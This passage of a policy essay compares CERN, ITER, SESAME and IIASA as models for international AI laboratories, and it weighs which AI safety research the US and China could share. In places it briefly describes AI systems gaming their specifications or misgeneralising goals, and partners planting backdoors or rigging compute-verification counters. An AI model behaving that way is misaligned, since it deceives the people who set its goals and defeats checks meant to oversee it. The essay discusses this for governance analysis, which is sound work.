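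*Science4Peace in difficult times* (Van Mechelen, 2023) describes a different solution at Belle II, a particle physics experiment in Japan. The experiment removed everyone's institute and country from the author list and added a statement that its acknowledgements did not endorse any institute or government. DESY, a German national laboratory, was much stricter. It banned publications with co-authors at Russian institutes, barred those institutes' staff from visiting and restricted their access to its computers.

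The treaty gave scientists at CERN some protection. They settled authorship by a vote among themselves, and the Russians already there could keep working for more than two and a half years after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Why Dubna stayed

By contrast, a Council vote in June 2024 on ending CERN's agreement with the institute in Dubna fell short of the required two-thirds. The agreement was due to expire in January 2025. Thirteen of the 23 members wanted to end it, three fewer than needed, according to the Russian science outlet T-invariant, whose article appears in Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). Many of the others abstained, and Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* names only Hungary as clearly opposed to the exclusion.

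CERN's spokesman justified the exception by saying that the institute is an international organisation like CERN. That is formally true, but nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees come from Russia. President Putin visited a week before the vote and praised the institute's work as important to Russia's security. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the CERN Council, warned in The Times that the institute was a back door for Russian spies, even though CERN publishes its results.

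The exception is also narrow. The restrictions of March 2022 still apply, so the two laboratories cannot start joint projects, and only scientists who were already involved with CERN may take part. CERN's spokesman called the remaining relations symbolic. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a page for visiting scientists, still describes the institute as participating under those limits.

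Some physicists had hoped that colleagues forced out of CERN could take a post at Dubna and return as members of an international body, but Russia helped to close this route too. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and is close to Putin, forbade his employees to try it. He called the break with CERN a "gift" because it brought Russian specialists home. The Dubna agreement survived, but it offers almost nothing to early-career Russian physicists.

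### Rivals as full members: ITER and SESAME

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a better test of joint ownership. Its 33 participating countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the members of the European Union, share a cost that few would want to meet alone. Europe carries 45.6 percent of the construction costs and Russia 9.1 percent, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026), an Armenian article based on Euronews' reporting. Members contribute parts as well as money. Russia supplies gyrotrons, which heat the fuel with electromagnetic waves, and a large magnet coil that helps shape the hot fuel.

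Russia still belonged to ITER in September 2026, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports, although the EU had by then excluded Russian state institutions from its own research programmes. ITER's rules do not allow members to expel one another, and the project depends on Russian components, including a coil and gyrotrons. It is hard to tell how much each of these protects Russia's membership. A state joining an AI laboratory might want both a seat that other members cannot take away and a contribution that they cannot easily replace.

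SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan modelled on CERN, brought together countries with even worse relations. When it opened in 2017, its members included Israel, Iran, Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority. The laboratory has a synchrotron, a ring in which electrons give off intense X-rays that researchers use to study materials, proteins and archaeological finds. Financial sanctions made it difficult for Iran to pay its share. Many countries have synchrotrons, so the members have little to fear from one another's results. SESAME is therefore an encouraging example for shared science in general but a less useful one for frontier AI.

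Scientists in all these laboratories decide how to run experiments and interpret data with little government interference, so the research is well insulated. Membership and funding are hardly insulated at all, because the scientists' governments decide who belongs and who pays.

### Three plans for AI

The phrase "CERN for AI" is older than the current generation of AI systems. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces it to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, who wanted a publicly funded laboratory that would share its results with the world. People now use the phrase for some very different institutions.

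The most detailed European plan comes from a Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Its first report, *CERN for AI*, came out in September 2024 under the organisation's earlier name, the International Center for Future Generations. The proposed laboratory's main task would be to make AI trustworthy, and it would back several lines of research at once because nobody knows which will succeed. The think tank wants €30–35 billion over three years to give the laboratory competitive computing power.

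The Centre for Future Generations' follow-up, *Building CERN for AI*, explains who would run the laboratory. Expert boards would advise, and the member countries would keep ultimate control. The first members would be the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area, along with trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later in a lower tier without access to sensitive technology. The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of research body that the EU can create under its existing treaties, so the founders would not need to negotiate a new convention like CERN's.

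The initial membership deliberately excludes the United States and China. Pataki and Reddel, two of the think tank's staff, argue in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the leading countries will strengthen their position unless Europe makes a large effort of its own. They present the laboratory as a way to secure Europe's economy and its standing in the world. This may be a good reason to build it, but the laboratory would then be a third competitor, with researchers in Beijing and California outside it.

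Hausenloy and colleagues propose a much more radical plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Their consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would make it illegal for anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Leading experts from many countries would work in one secure facility to design powerful and safe systems.

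*Taking control* (2023) makes the consortium part of a wider set of policies. The consortium would also distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world and help to stop others from developing dangerous systems illegally. The main argument for the plan is that it would end the race. Researchers who know that nobody else is allowed to train a larger model could take as long as they need to make theirs safe.

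*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a smaller "AI Safety Project" that would do only technical safety research. The project would have substantial computing power and its own engineers, and it would obtain AI models through agreements with leading developers. The paper cites CERN and ITER as precedents but adds that governments need not own the project.

### Where AI differs from particle physics

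CERN's founders gave up little when they banned military work and secrecy, because nobody expected proton collisions to yield weapons or large profits. Member states do benefit economically from CERN in other ways. Lithuania applied for full membership in September 2026, and its foreign minister argued that joining would strengthen the country's economic security, according to tv3.lt's *Sinkevičius ir ministrai su CERN vadovu aptarė Lietuvos siekį* (2026). CERN lists 61 Lithuanian firms as suppliers. But these gains come from building the machine and training people to use it, so a country can enjoy them without hiding results from its neighbours.

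A frontier model, by contrast, is valuable in itself, because a company can sell access to it and an army or intelligence service can use it. A ban on military work would also be difficult to apply, because the same model may help a hospital find weaknesses in its software and help an attacker exploit them. Even if the laboratory refused military contracts, it could not easily produce a powerful general model that was of no use to soldiers.

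Physicists also needed to share a machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that CERN, ITER and the International Space Station all had fixed costs too large for a university and, in some cases, for a country. High fixed costs are a good argument for giving academics a shared supply of computing power, and perhaps for a laboratory run jointly by medium-sized states. They are a weak reason for the United States and China to join a shared laboratory, since companies in both countries already train frontier models on their own computers.

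Computing power is also easier to divide than a collider, because half a data centre can still train a smaller model or run tests. Kimmo Koski, who directs Finland's national computing centre, prefers to build on EuroHPC, a European partnership that already runs shared supercomputers. He told Research Professional News (*‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, 2025) that EuroHPC was a solid foundation and that planners should think harder about what extra capacity would achieve.

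Hausenloy and colleagues misleadingly compare their consortium's monopoly to CERN's exclusive access to its collider. CERN controls its own machine but has never been able to stop anyone from building another. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own laboratory at Dubna, which did CERN no harm. But a single rival laboratory would defeat the consortium's purpose, because the consortium's scientists would have to hurry.

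The monopoly would therefore have to come from law, and every state able to train a frontier model would have to enforce it. Enforcement would require knowing where the necessary chips are, but Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that most companies could buy such chips and that nobody tracked them. Their proposal addresses the danger of a race more directly than the other two proposals, but it requires far more agreement between governments than CERN did. It would not help scientists whose governments are not cooperating.

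CERN's duty to publish reassures both members and outsiders, but an AI laboratory could not take back a dangerous model once it had released it. The consortium would be highly secure, and the European plan keeps some technology from lower-tier members. Both choices are sensible, but secrecy would make members worry about spies, as Ukraine's delegate did even at a laboratory that publishes everything. States left outside would lose access to the results as well as to the laboratory.

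Supporters of a joint laboratory can point to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests that frontier development may be easier to keep safe and secure in one international institution than in many separate ones. The laboratory could also choose among several ways of giving outsiders limited access to its model, instead of releasing it fully or not at all. The argument is reasonable if the leading developers move their work into the laboratory, but if they carry on outside, the laboratory becomes one more place from which someone could steal a model.

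International laboratories are also slow to set up. CERN needed more than four years to get from a resolution to a working treaty, and ITER's members are still building their reactor almost two decades after they began. Such delays matter less in fundamental physics than in AI, where a frontier model can fall behind within months. If an AI laboratory took as long to set up as CERN, the technology would be different from what its founders had planned for by the time it opened. The Centre for Future Generations chose the Joint Undertaking partly for this reason, claiming that it would let the laboratory act like a technology start-up while remaining accountable as an EU institution. This would avoid years of treaty-making, but the members would still have to agree on funding.

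That agreement is not close. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU funding for a partnership that she compared to CERN. This is about two-thirds of the lower end of the think tank's estimate. Pataki and Reddel argue in *EU needs a CERN moment* that the full cost is justified because Europe missed the last technology boom and must not miss another. Their argument is about European prosperity, so it gives an American or Chinese government no reason to contribute.

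### A laboratory for safety research alone

Most of these difficulties are smaller if the laboratory does not try to build frontier models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how to understand and control AI systems, from laboratories that would develop AI for purposes such as clean energy or medicine. The AI Safety Project is a plan for the first kind of laboratory. It would not need the largest data centres, and it could publish more of its work, except for tests that could also serve as instructions for an attack.

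CERN's founders made cooperation safer by restricting the laboratory to particle physics and excluding work close to weapons. An AI laboratory could similarly admit rivals more easily if it restricted itself to subjects on which a leak would do little harm. Chinese and American members would then have less to fear from each other and less to gain by expelling each other.

Private founders could attempt such a laboratory, since *International Institutions for Advanced AI* does not require governments to own it and proposes drawing on expertise in companies and civil society. They would not face the kind of vote that removed the Russian institutes from CERN, but they would lack what states provided there, including guaranteed contributions and legal immunities. Scientific academies have tried an intermediate arrangement at IIASA, an institute in Austria that they own on their countries' behalf.

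Access to models would be the harder problem for a private laboratory. CERN owns the machine its physicists use, but scientists in the AI Safety Project would study models owned by companies. Each company could end its agreement to give access, and its government could force it to, as the US order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

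## An institute owned by scientific academies: IIASA

Scientists from rival states have worked together since the 1970s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, near Vienna. They study civilian problems such as air pollution and energy supply by modelling how a change in one part of a system affects the rest. Unlike CERN, which belongs to states that signed a treaty, IIASA was founded by scientific organisations, many of them national academies, which signed a charter and paid their dues mostly with government money. In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to keep funding the American dues.

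### Six years of negotiation

The idea for IIASA came from President Lyndon Johnson's advisers, who in 1966 were looking for ways to "build bridges" to the Soviet bloc and suggested an East–West institute for the study of management. Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser and by then president of the Ford Foundation, to explore it. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Dzhermen Gvishiani, deputy chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology and son-in-law of the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin. McDonald (1998), who worked at IIASA and thinks it succeeded, reconstructs their talks in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, mainly from American documents.

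The main obstacle was East Germany, which Gvishiani wanted to include but the United States did not recognise as a state. The negotiators therefore made the institute nongovernmental, so that scientific bodies could sign the charter without any government recognising another. Howard Raiffa, the Harvard professor who became the first director, recalled in 1992 that nobody was very clear what "nongovernmental" meant, since governments were going to pay. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency, funded the institute through the National Academy of Sciences, a private body.

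This form also kept the Soviet Foreign Ministry largely out of the talks, which gave Gvishiani more freedom. But at a London meeting in December 1970 that the four negotiators described as "completely informal and unofficial", they all confirmed for the record that they had authority to negotiate for their governments.

The same problem helped decide the site. The Americans preferred Paris or London, but France could match Austria's offer of tax and customs privileges only through an agreement between governments, and neither West Germany nor the United States would sign one alongside East Germany. Austria was also neutral and cheaper. Twelve organisations met in London to found the institute in October 1972, six years after Johnson's advisers had suggested it.

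### What the members agreed

The American and Soviet members each paid a third of the dues, and the others split the rest. Raiffa recalled that the United States offered $2 million a year and was surprised when the Soviets agreed to match it in convertible currency. The director was an American, and Gvishiani chaired the governing council. Important decisions needed the consent of three-quarters of the founding members, so either bloc could veto them. In practice, the council almost always talked until everyone agreed.

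Choosing staff caused more trouble. Eastern negotiators wanted national quotas, while Western ones wanted the director to choose. After about six months of argument, the Soviet side agreed to submit lists of candidates and to consider adding names if Raiffa wanted none of them. By the end of his three-year term, he could recruit Soviet scientists who were not on a list. The Eastern members and Japan also wanted to approve publications in advance, but they settled for a printed disclaimer that the views were the authors' own.

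The institute did no military or secret research, and it avoided some civilian subjects too. In 1974 the council rejected a summer study of deep-sea mining because governments were negotiating the law of the sea. Gvishiani asked Raiffa to leave out population, which Soviet doctrine treated as a capitalist problem. Three years later a Soviet review criticised the programme for omitting population, so the two men included it in a project on food. Raiffa generally favoured long-range questions because he expected governments to interfere with them less.

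Private money helped Raiffa avoid the institute's bureaucracy. Every institute cheque needed the signature of his Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow, and a payment of $50 could take three weeks. The Ford Foundation gave Raiffa a discretionary fund of $300,000. He spent from it first and then asked the council to repay the money, which it always did.

### From a model of acid rain to a treaty

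IIASA's best-known contribution to a treaty is a computer model called RAINS, which its Acid Rain Project developed between 1984 and 1987. Sulphur dioxide from a power station can travel hundreds of kilometres before it comes down and acidifies a lake or forest, often in another country. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30 percent. A uniform percentage cut is easy to negotiate, but it doesn't account for where the sulphur lands or what it costs to remove.

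RAINS estimated each country's emissions from its energy use and other activities, and the cost of reducing them. It then used a source–receptor matrix, a table of how much of each country's pollution comes down in each place. If country i emits Ei tonnes and a fraction tij of that lands on place j, then the total falling on place j is

Dj = t1j E1 + t2j E2 + … + background

The model compared this total with the place's critical load, which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly deposition at which long-term harm to ecosystems is unlikely. Finally, the model could search for the set of national cuts that met a chosen target everywhere at the lowest total cost.

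Suppose that two countries, A and B, each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur, and that 40 percent of A's and 10 percent of B's falls on the same forest. The forest receives 50,000 tonnes and can tolerate 38,000. If both countries cut emissions by the same percentage, each must cut 24 percent. At €500 a tonne, each pays €12 million, for a total of €24 million. If A alone cuts 30,000 tonnes, the forest gets the same protection for €15 million. The total is €9 million lower, but A pays €3 million more, so the countries still have something to bargain over.

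Negotiators used the model in this way for the Second Sulphur Protocol of 1994, according to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* calls it the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement. Both accounts are IIASA's own, but AirClim also reports that maps of critical loads were important in the negotiations.

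The reasons Eastern governments trusted the model are less clear. Their own academies helped to run the institute, and its research was open, so they did not have to rely on figures from a Western ministry. The model also left the political decision to them, because delegates could choose how much protection they wanted and see what it would cost. RAINS gave delegates prices and alternatives as well as a forecast of the damage. Hordijk and Amann (2007), who led the work at different times, write that applied scientists commonly believe a convincing forecast alone should be enough to make governments act.

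The 1994 protocol came after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so it was not an agreement between Cold War blocs. But the UN Economic Commission for Europe, to which both blocs belonged, had been using RAINS since 1986. Governments were also already negotiating under a 1979 convention on air pollution and needed this kind of calculation.

### The American withdrawal

In 1981 a British magazine accused Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned at once and went home. By then the Reagan administration had proposed halving the budget of the NSF division that paid the American dues. The division chose to stop funding IIASA, citing other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again from the next budget, this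 time also citing national security.

The president of the National Academy of Sciences wrote to the White House in March 1982 that the academy had reviewed classified documents and believed it should stay in IIASA. Reagan's science adviser replied that the decision stood. On the same day, Reagan explained the decision to Bruno Kreisky, the Austrian chancellor, in a letter that has since been declassified (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *International Institute for Applied System Analysis*). He mentioned the budget, the espionage case and the repression in Poland. He also complained that the Soviets and Eastern Europeans got access to Western scientists, techniques and data banks and gave nothing comparable in return. The academy left at the end of the year.

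Former directors and other American supporters had already begun looking for a replacement, and they found the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society in Massachusetts. The Academy took over the membership on 1 January 1983 and asked foundations and companies for money. For example, the Mellon Foundation's *International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis* (1983) records a grant of $20,000 to send young Americans to the summer programme.

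In its first year the American Academy raised $1.15 million, or 57 percent of what it owed. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as in 1982, but refused the yearly increases for inflation. Britain's Royal Society left too. A British engineering body was willing to replace it but could not find the money, so British membership ended. By 1987 the American member was paying about half its share, and most Eastern European members had cut their hard-currency payments in proportion. The council then rewrote the schedule of dues to match what members were actually paying.

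The US government resumed funding IIASA slowly. Congress set aside $500,000 for IIASA projects in the 1986 budget, but the National Security Council rejected the research proposal in March 1987, a year and a half after the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had submitted it. Later proposals were more successful, and the NSF provided $845,000 for 1989. In December 1989, President George H. W. Bush decided to support the institute again. Full funding resumed in 1992, according to the academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

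### Why it survived

The charter allowed American membership to survive because the US government was not itself a member and so could not resign. It could only stop funding the member organisation, which another could then replace. The British had the same right to a replacement but lost their membership because they did not raise the money, as the Americans did. McDonald considers the American Academy's fundraising unique in the institute's history and attributes it largely to private foundations in the United States, whose interests and wealth suited the task.

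Supporters in the United States also needed their government's tolerance. The administration promised that it would neither help nor oppose their search for a new member. If it had forbidden Americans to take part, private donations would have been useless.

The Soviet Union could easily have ended the institute by leaving. Its leaders decided to leave in 1982 because they saw little reason to pay when Washington did not. Gvishiani organised lobbying that won over his superior, who persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB and soon the country's leader. Having several other members also helped. McDonald doubts that an institute with only American and Soviet members would have lasted seven years without White House support.

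### How independent the academies were

The National Academy of Sciences was free to disagree with the president and did so in writing, but it could not remain a member of IIASA without government money. The American Academy could be a member without it because it had other donors.

The governments that funded the institute also had preferences about its research. When Bush restored support, his officials wanted work on global environmental change and on the economies of the former communist countries. The institute's next strategic plan, adopted in 1991, concentrated on these two subjects. Washington's preferences clearly influenced the plan, though it did not simply impose them, since other members wanted much the same. Within the chosen subjects, the scientists had considerable independence. The director hired them, they published under their own names, and by McDonald's account governments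 largely left their work alone.

However, he found little evidence that the understanding people gained at Laxenburg systematically reached policymakers in any member country, outside the negotiations IIASA was asked to serve. Solly Zuckerman, the British scientist who had chaired the planning, wrote in 1988 that there was "little to boast about" so far in East–West understanding.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both countries' academies were members of IIASA. In IIASA's *Annual report 2022* (2023), its director general says that the war directly affected the institute's finances, and that the institute absorbed the effects internally and by adding members. IIASA kept both academies, and the member list in IIASA (2026) still includes them, along with organisations from Israel and Iran. By contrast, ALLEA, a federation of European academies, suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies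 within two weeks of the invasion, according to Academia Europaea's *ALLEA suspends the Russian and Belorussian Academies*. Putting academies in charge therefore does not guarantee that scientific ties will survive a war.

IIASA is also less of an academies' institute than it was. The American member is now the NSF itself and the Chinese member is the National Natural Science Foundation of China, both state funding agencies. Slovakia's member is a ministry. If an American president turned against the institute again, its supporters would have to find a new private member, as they did in 1982, and this time the departing member would be part of the government. The institute has also had financial difficulties, and in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) IIASA welcomes China's decision to double its contribution from 2026. The increase will help the budget but also make losing China more damaging.

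### An AI safety institute on the same model

In *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, published in The National Interest, Anthony De Luca-Baratta proposes an AI version of IIASA. He wrote the article as an intern at the Center for the National Interest, an American think tank. The United States and China would jointly fund an International AI Safety Institute. Leading researchers from around the world would work there on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

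He gives two examples of what can go wrong. In specification gaming, a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, a system behaves well in training but has learned a different goal, which shows only when conditions change. Scientists would have broad freedom to choose their methods, while policymakers and experts would set standards to keep the work on the most pressing problems.

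De Luca-Baratta also proposes a weaker version, in which each government would fund alignment research at home and the two countries' researchers would meet at annual conferences and cooperate informally in between. This is coordination with a little collaboration. It avoids most of the issues that took IIASA's founders six years to settle, since nobody has to agree on a site, a director or a voting rule. Foundations could pay for it if the governments would not.

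The parallel version would lose some of the benefits of working in one building. IIASA recruited the American demographer James Vaupel and the Soviet mathematician Anatoli Yashin for different projects. They met there in 1981, began working together, and wrote at least 13 joint papers while at the institute. An annual conference can introduce two such people, but they would then need permission and money to keep working together.

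De Luca-Baratta argues that espionage and theft never became major problems at IIASA because it did only non-secret research. Most alignment research is also public, he argues, and solutions tend not to be classified or proprietary. This is convincing for theory and small experiments, because Americans who intend to publish a method anyway lose little by developing it with Chinese colleagues. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1987) defended IIASA on similar grounds, writing that its offices were unlocked, its experts studied subjects such as water pollution, and its computers were "not only ordinary but antiquated".

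As a history of IIASA, however, the claim is too generous. Among people who knew of the classified record, McDonald found some who thought it fully justified the American withdrawal and others who called it an embarrassment to the intelligence services. Whatever Soviet agents did or did not take, suspicion of them was one reason the institute lost its regular American government funding for most of a decade. The accusation against Belozerov did not concern the institute's research. Open publication does not protect an institute against that kind of charge, because a spy can use a job there as cover for work elsewhere.

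The claim also assumes that published results are the only thing worth taking. American intelligence officials who reviewed IIASA's request for funds in 1986 worried that Soviet scientists could learn about advanced American technology from their colleagues, put the institute's modelling to military use and perhaps gain access to supercomputers that the United States was trying to deny them. They concluded that IIASA, as organised, could not prevent this. They may have exaggerated the danger from a centre that studied acid rain and population, and they did see a possible American gain in theoretical mathematics, where the Soviets were strong. Their reasoning applies better to AI, because researchers testing an unreleased frontier model would work close to its weights and to the people who trained it, and these remain valuable even if every paper is public.

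Access to computers would be a particular difficulty for a shared AI institute. In 1970 Soviet negotiators hinted that they might require IIASA to be exempt from the American embargo on computer exports. The Americans ignored the hint and the Soviets dropped it, which was easier because the planned research did not depend on the most advanced machines. Much AI research does depend on them, so China would have good reason to press for access to advanced chips, and the United States to refuse it.

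As with a "CERN for AI Safety", the founders could remove much of the danger by restricting the work, in this case to open-weight models, modest computers and publishable methods. The institute could still do useful work, because many of the known examples of specification gaming come from small systems. This work would resemble the long-range research Raiffa preferred. But the institute could not test the newest closed models, and the dual-use risk RAND describes would remain.

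The United States and China could try a small AI alignment programme at IIASA in Laxenburg without writing a new charter, since both already have member organisations in the institute. IIASA's director general, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, names "unbridled AI" among the challenges that call for systems analysis. The programme would need new money and specialists, and either government could still refuse to support it because both member organisations are state agencies.

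## Which AI safety research rivals can share

IIASA's members kept to subjects such as acid rain, where a leak would do little harm. AI safety researchers have a harder choice of subjects, because some are closely related to weapons or trade secrets. Many American and Chinese scientists have already made that choice themselves by writing papers together.

### What joint papers show

From 2017 to 2022, researchers at American institutions wrote more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country. Bucknall and colleagues took that finding from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), an American project that tracks research. ETO's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* counts a paper as joint if its authors belong to institutions in different countries. A paper from New York, Oxford and Peking universities therefore counts once each as American-British,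 American-Chinese and British-Chinese, and a Chinese citizen working at Berkeley counts as American. ETO relies mainly on English-language sources, which omit many Chinese papers, and its figures for recent years are incomplete.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* defines AI safety very broadly, but even by that definition, safety made up only about 2 percent of all AI research. The paper calls its results estimates because a machine-learning model picks out the relevant papers and sometimes picks the wrong ones.

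Joint papers between the United States and China can increase simply because both countries publish more, even if their ties grow no closer. ETO counted 11,829 safety articles published from 2019 to 2024 with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Over that period, annual output grew by 66 percent in the United States and 365 percent in China.

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) use nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, and correct for how much each country collaborates abroad. They give the example of France, which wrote 198 papers with Italy in 2021 and only 52 with Tunisia. But those 52 were almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were about 5 percent of Italy's, so France mattered more to Tunisia than to Italy. For every pair of countries, the researchers compared the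 actual number of joint papers with the number expected if each country kept its total of foreign collaborations but chose its partners at random.

American and Chinese scientists wrote more papers together over time, but fewer than the model predicted, and the shortfall became more significant between 2000 and 2021. So the two countries can be each other's most frequent partners and still collaborate less than their size would suggest. The same study found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel were moving closer to both countries. A private project that struggles to link researchers in Beijing and California directly might do better with a partner in one of these six countries.

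Evidence for the years after 2021 is thinner but suggests that collaboration declined. Joint American and Chinese research across all fields reportedly fell by 5 percent in 2021, though ETO saw no decline in AI that year. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors fell between 2020 and 2024, and links this to less collaboration between the two countries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million publications and date the peak of collaboration to 2017–2021. They call 2022–2025 a period of "strategic bifurcation".

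None of these newer studies reports AI safety separately. The closest is *Whose fairness?* (2026), which counts papers on bias in AI systems. It lists 13 papers written by Americans and Chinese together, compared with 29 by Americans and Britons. The 13 make up more than a fifth of the Chinese papers in the sample and about 3 percent of the American ones, so in this small field the Chinese side would lose proportionally more from a break. The low number also suggests that any estimate of collaboration on AI safety depends heavily on which papers count as safety research.

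Counting papers leaves out conversations that never lead to one. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. She wants online platforms or meetings in third countries where they can compare methods without fearing for their next visa.

### Four risks and four areas

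To judge whether a project is safe to share, scientists can use the framework that Bucknall and colleagues published in April 2025, which covers four risks. The joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways. It could help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead. It could also expose other national secrets; for example, researchers estimating what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to a country's networks may need to know how those networks are built. Finally, a partner could use the project to do damage, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides will use.

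They ask these questions about four areas of research. Verification means methods of checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, infrastructure is the hardware and software that safety researchers work with, and evaluations are tests of AI models. The table gives the risk that Bucknall and colleagues assign to each area.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival | Exposure of secrets | Openings for sabotage |
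|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research is a good candidate for sharing because verification confirms something a developer has already claimed. Checking a claim that a model was trained on a particular dataset gives a yes or no answer, whereas investigating what data went into the model may reveal something unexpected. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let a country know in advance what its rival would be able to see. Observers could photograph the country only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply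 its own.

A protocol might set out what a developer should do when a model becomes dangerous, or which accidents it has to report and to whom. The drafters mostly write down what they all already know, and none of them needs access to a model. RAND also prefers non-technical subjects. It thinks the United States could learn from China's experience here, perhaps even more than in technical safety, where it judges the Americans to be clearly ahead. All three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, and American officials had little experience with it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) looked for common subjects in more than 40 policy and company documents. It considers ordinary risks too, such as unreliable systems and users who are not told enough.

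Sharing infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. Scientists could study safety on a shared computing cluster, but one partner could also tamper with it or use it to train a harmful model. Sharing does give each partner some chance of noticing what the other is doing. Software for running tests is much less risky to share than a cluster, since it reveals little about either country's own systems.

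Sharing evaluation methods can help a rival improve its models, because testers have to find out the most a model can do and so develop techniques for drawing out its best performance. One such technique, telling the model to "think step by step", raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

Rivals can thus cooperate more easily on verification and protocols because in both areas they can decide beforehand what each side will learn. They have less control over what a partner does with a computer or a testing technique after handing it over.

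### Proving how much computing a model took

Suppose that the United States and China agree to tell each other about any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. An American developer reports that it used 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and on average the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed. The total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

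which is about a third of the limit. The Chinese side wants proof. One possible method is to fit each chip with a tamper-resistant counter and let inspectors compare the counters with the declaration. American and Chinese engineers would design the counter together, so that both trusted it.

The design work would not teach anyone to build a better model. The reading itself might help China, but only a little. Someone who knows how much computing a model took and how well it performs can estimate how efficient its developer's methods are, which many companies would prefer to hide. The engineers could avoid this by having the device report only whether the total was above or below the limit.

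Exposing secrets is a more serious problem. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of the chips to design the counter, and inspectors who visit a data centre may see what hardware it uses and how the owner protects it. Some researchers are working on devices that do not depend on the details of the chip. These would reduce what engineers need to know, but inspectors could still learn secrets during a visit.

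An engineer could also sabotage the counters by building in a flaw that lets his own country's read low. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find faults, so that the flaw would be hard to hide. They also suggest guarding against physical tampering and adding other checks, such as spot checks of chip shipments. These checks would matter because even an accurate counter cannot reveal an undeclared second data centre.

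The project does fairly well on the four questions, but Bucknall and colleagues described such methods as still at an early stage. It would also be difficult to carry out privately. The American seismologists of 1986 could work nearly 200 kilometres from the test site, but these engineers would need the cooperation of chip makers and data-centre owners, and probably of both governments. University researchers could still design and attack a prototype on ordinary chips.

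### Testing whether a model helps to make a pathogen

If the laboratories in Beijing and California want to know whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, they could ask specialists to write questions about the steps where amateurs usually fail, then try hard to get correct answers out of the model. They could also run an uplift study, which compares the plans of people who had the model's help with the plans of people who did the same task without it.

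The test would do little to advance AI in general, because measuring a model does not make it more capable. However, a published score can become a target, and a developer who wanted a model that was good at this task could easily use the test to track progress. The techniques for drawing out the best answers could also help the rival with other tasks.

The questions are the main difficulty, because a list of the steps where amateurs fail is useful to an attacker even without the answers. Specialists who know those steps may have learned them in work on biological defence. If the developer lets both teams test a model before release, the foreign team also gets privileged access to the model and the testing system. Bucknall and colleagues think misuse of that access is unlikely to go completely unnoticed.

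The laboratories could reduce most of these risks by each writing their own questions, testing the same model and exchanging only the overall scores. But if the scores differed, they could not easily tell whether the model was inconsistent or one set of questions was harder. Early experiments suggest that one side could instead run a test in a sealed computing environment without being able to read the questions.

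Researchers in rival states could also start with tests of whether a model states falsehoods or shows bias, which require no secret knowledge. Testers in any field need to know whether a model has already seen the questions in its training data, since that inflates its score. Chinese and American researchers also have good reason to work together on multilingual tests, because each side knows a language and culture that the other may misjudge.

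### Where the ranking is open to dispute

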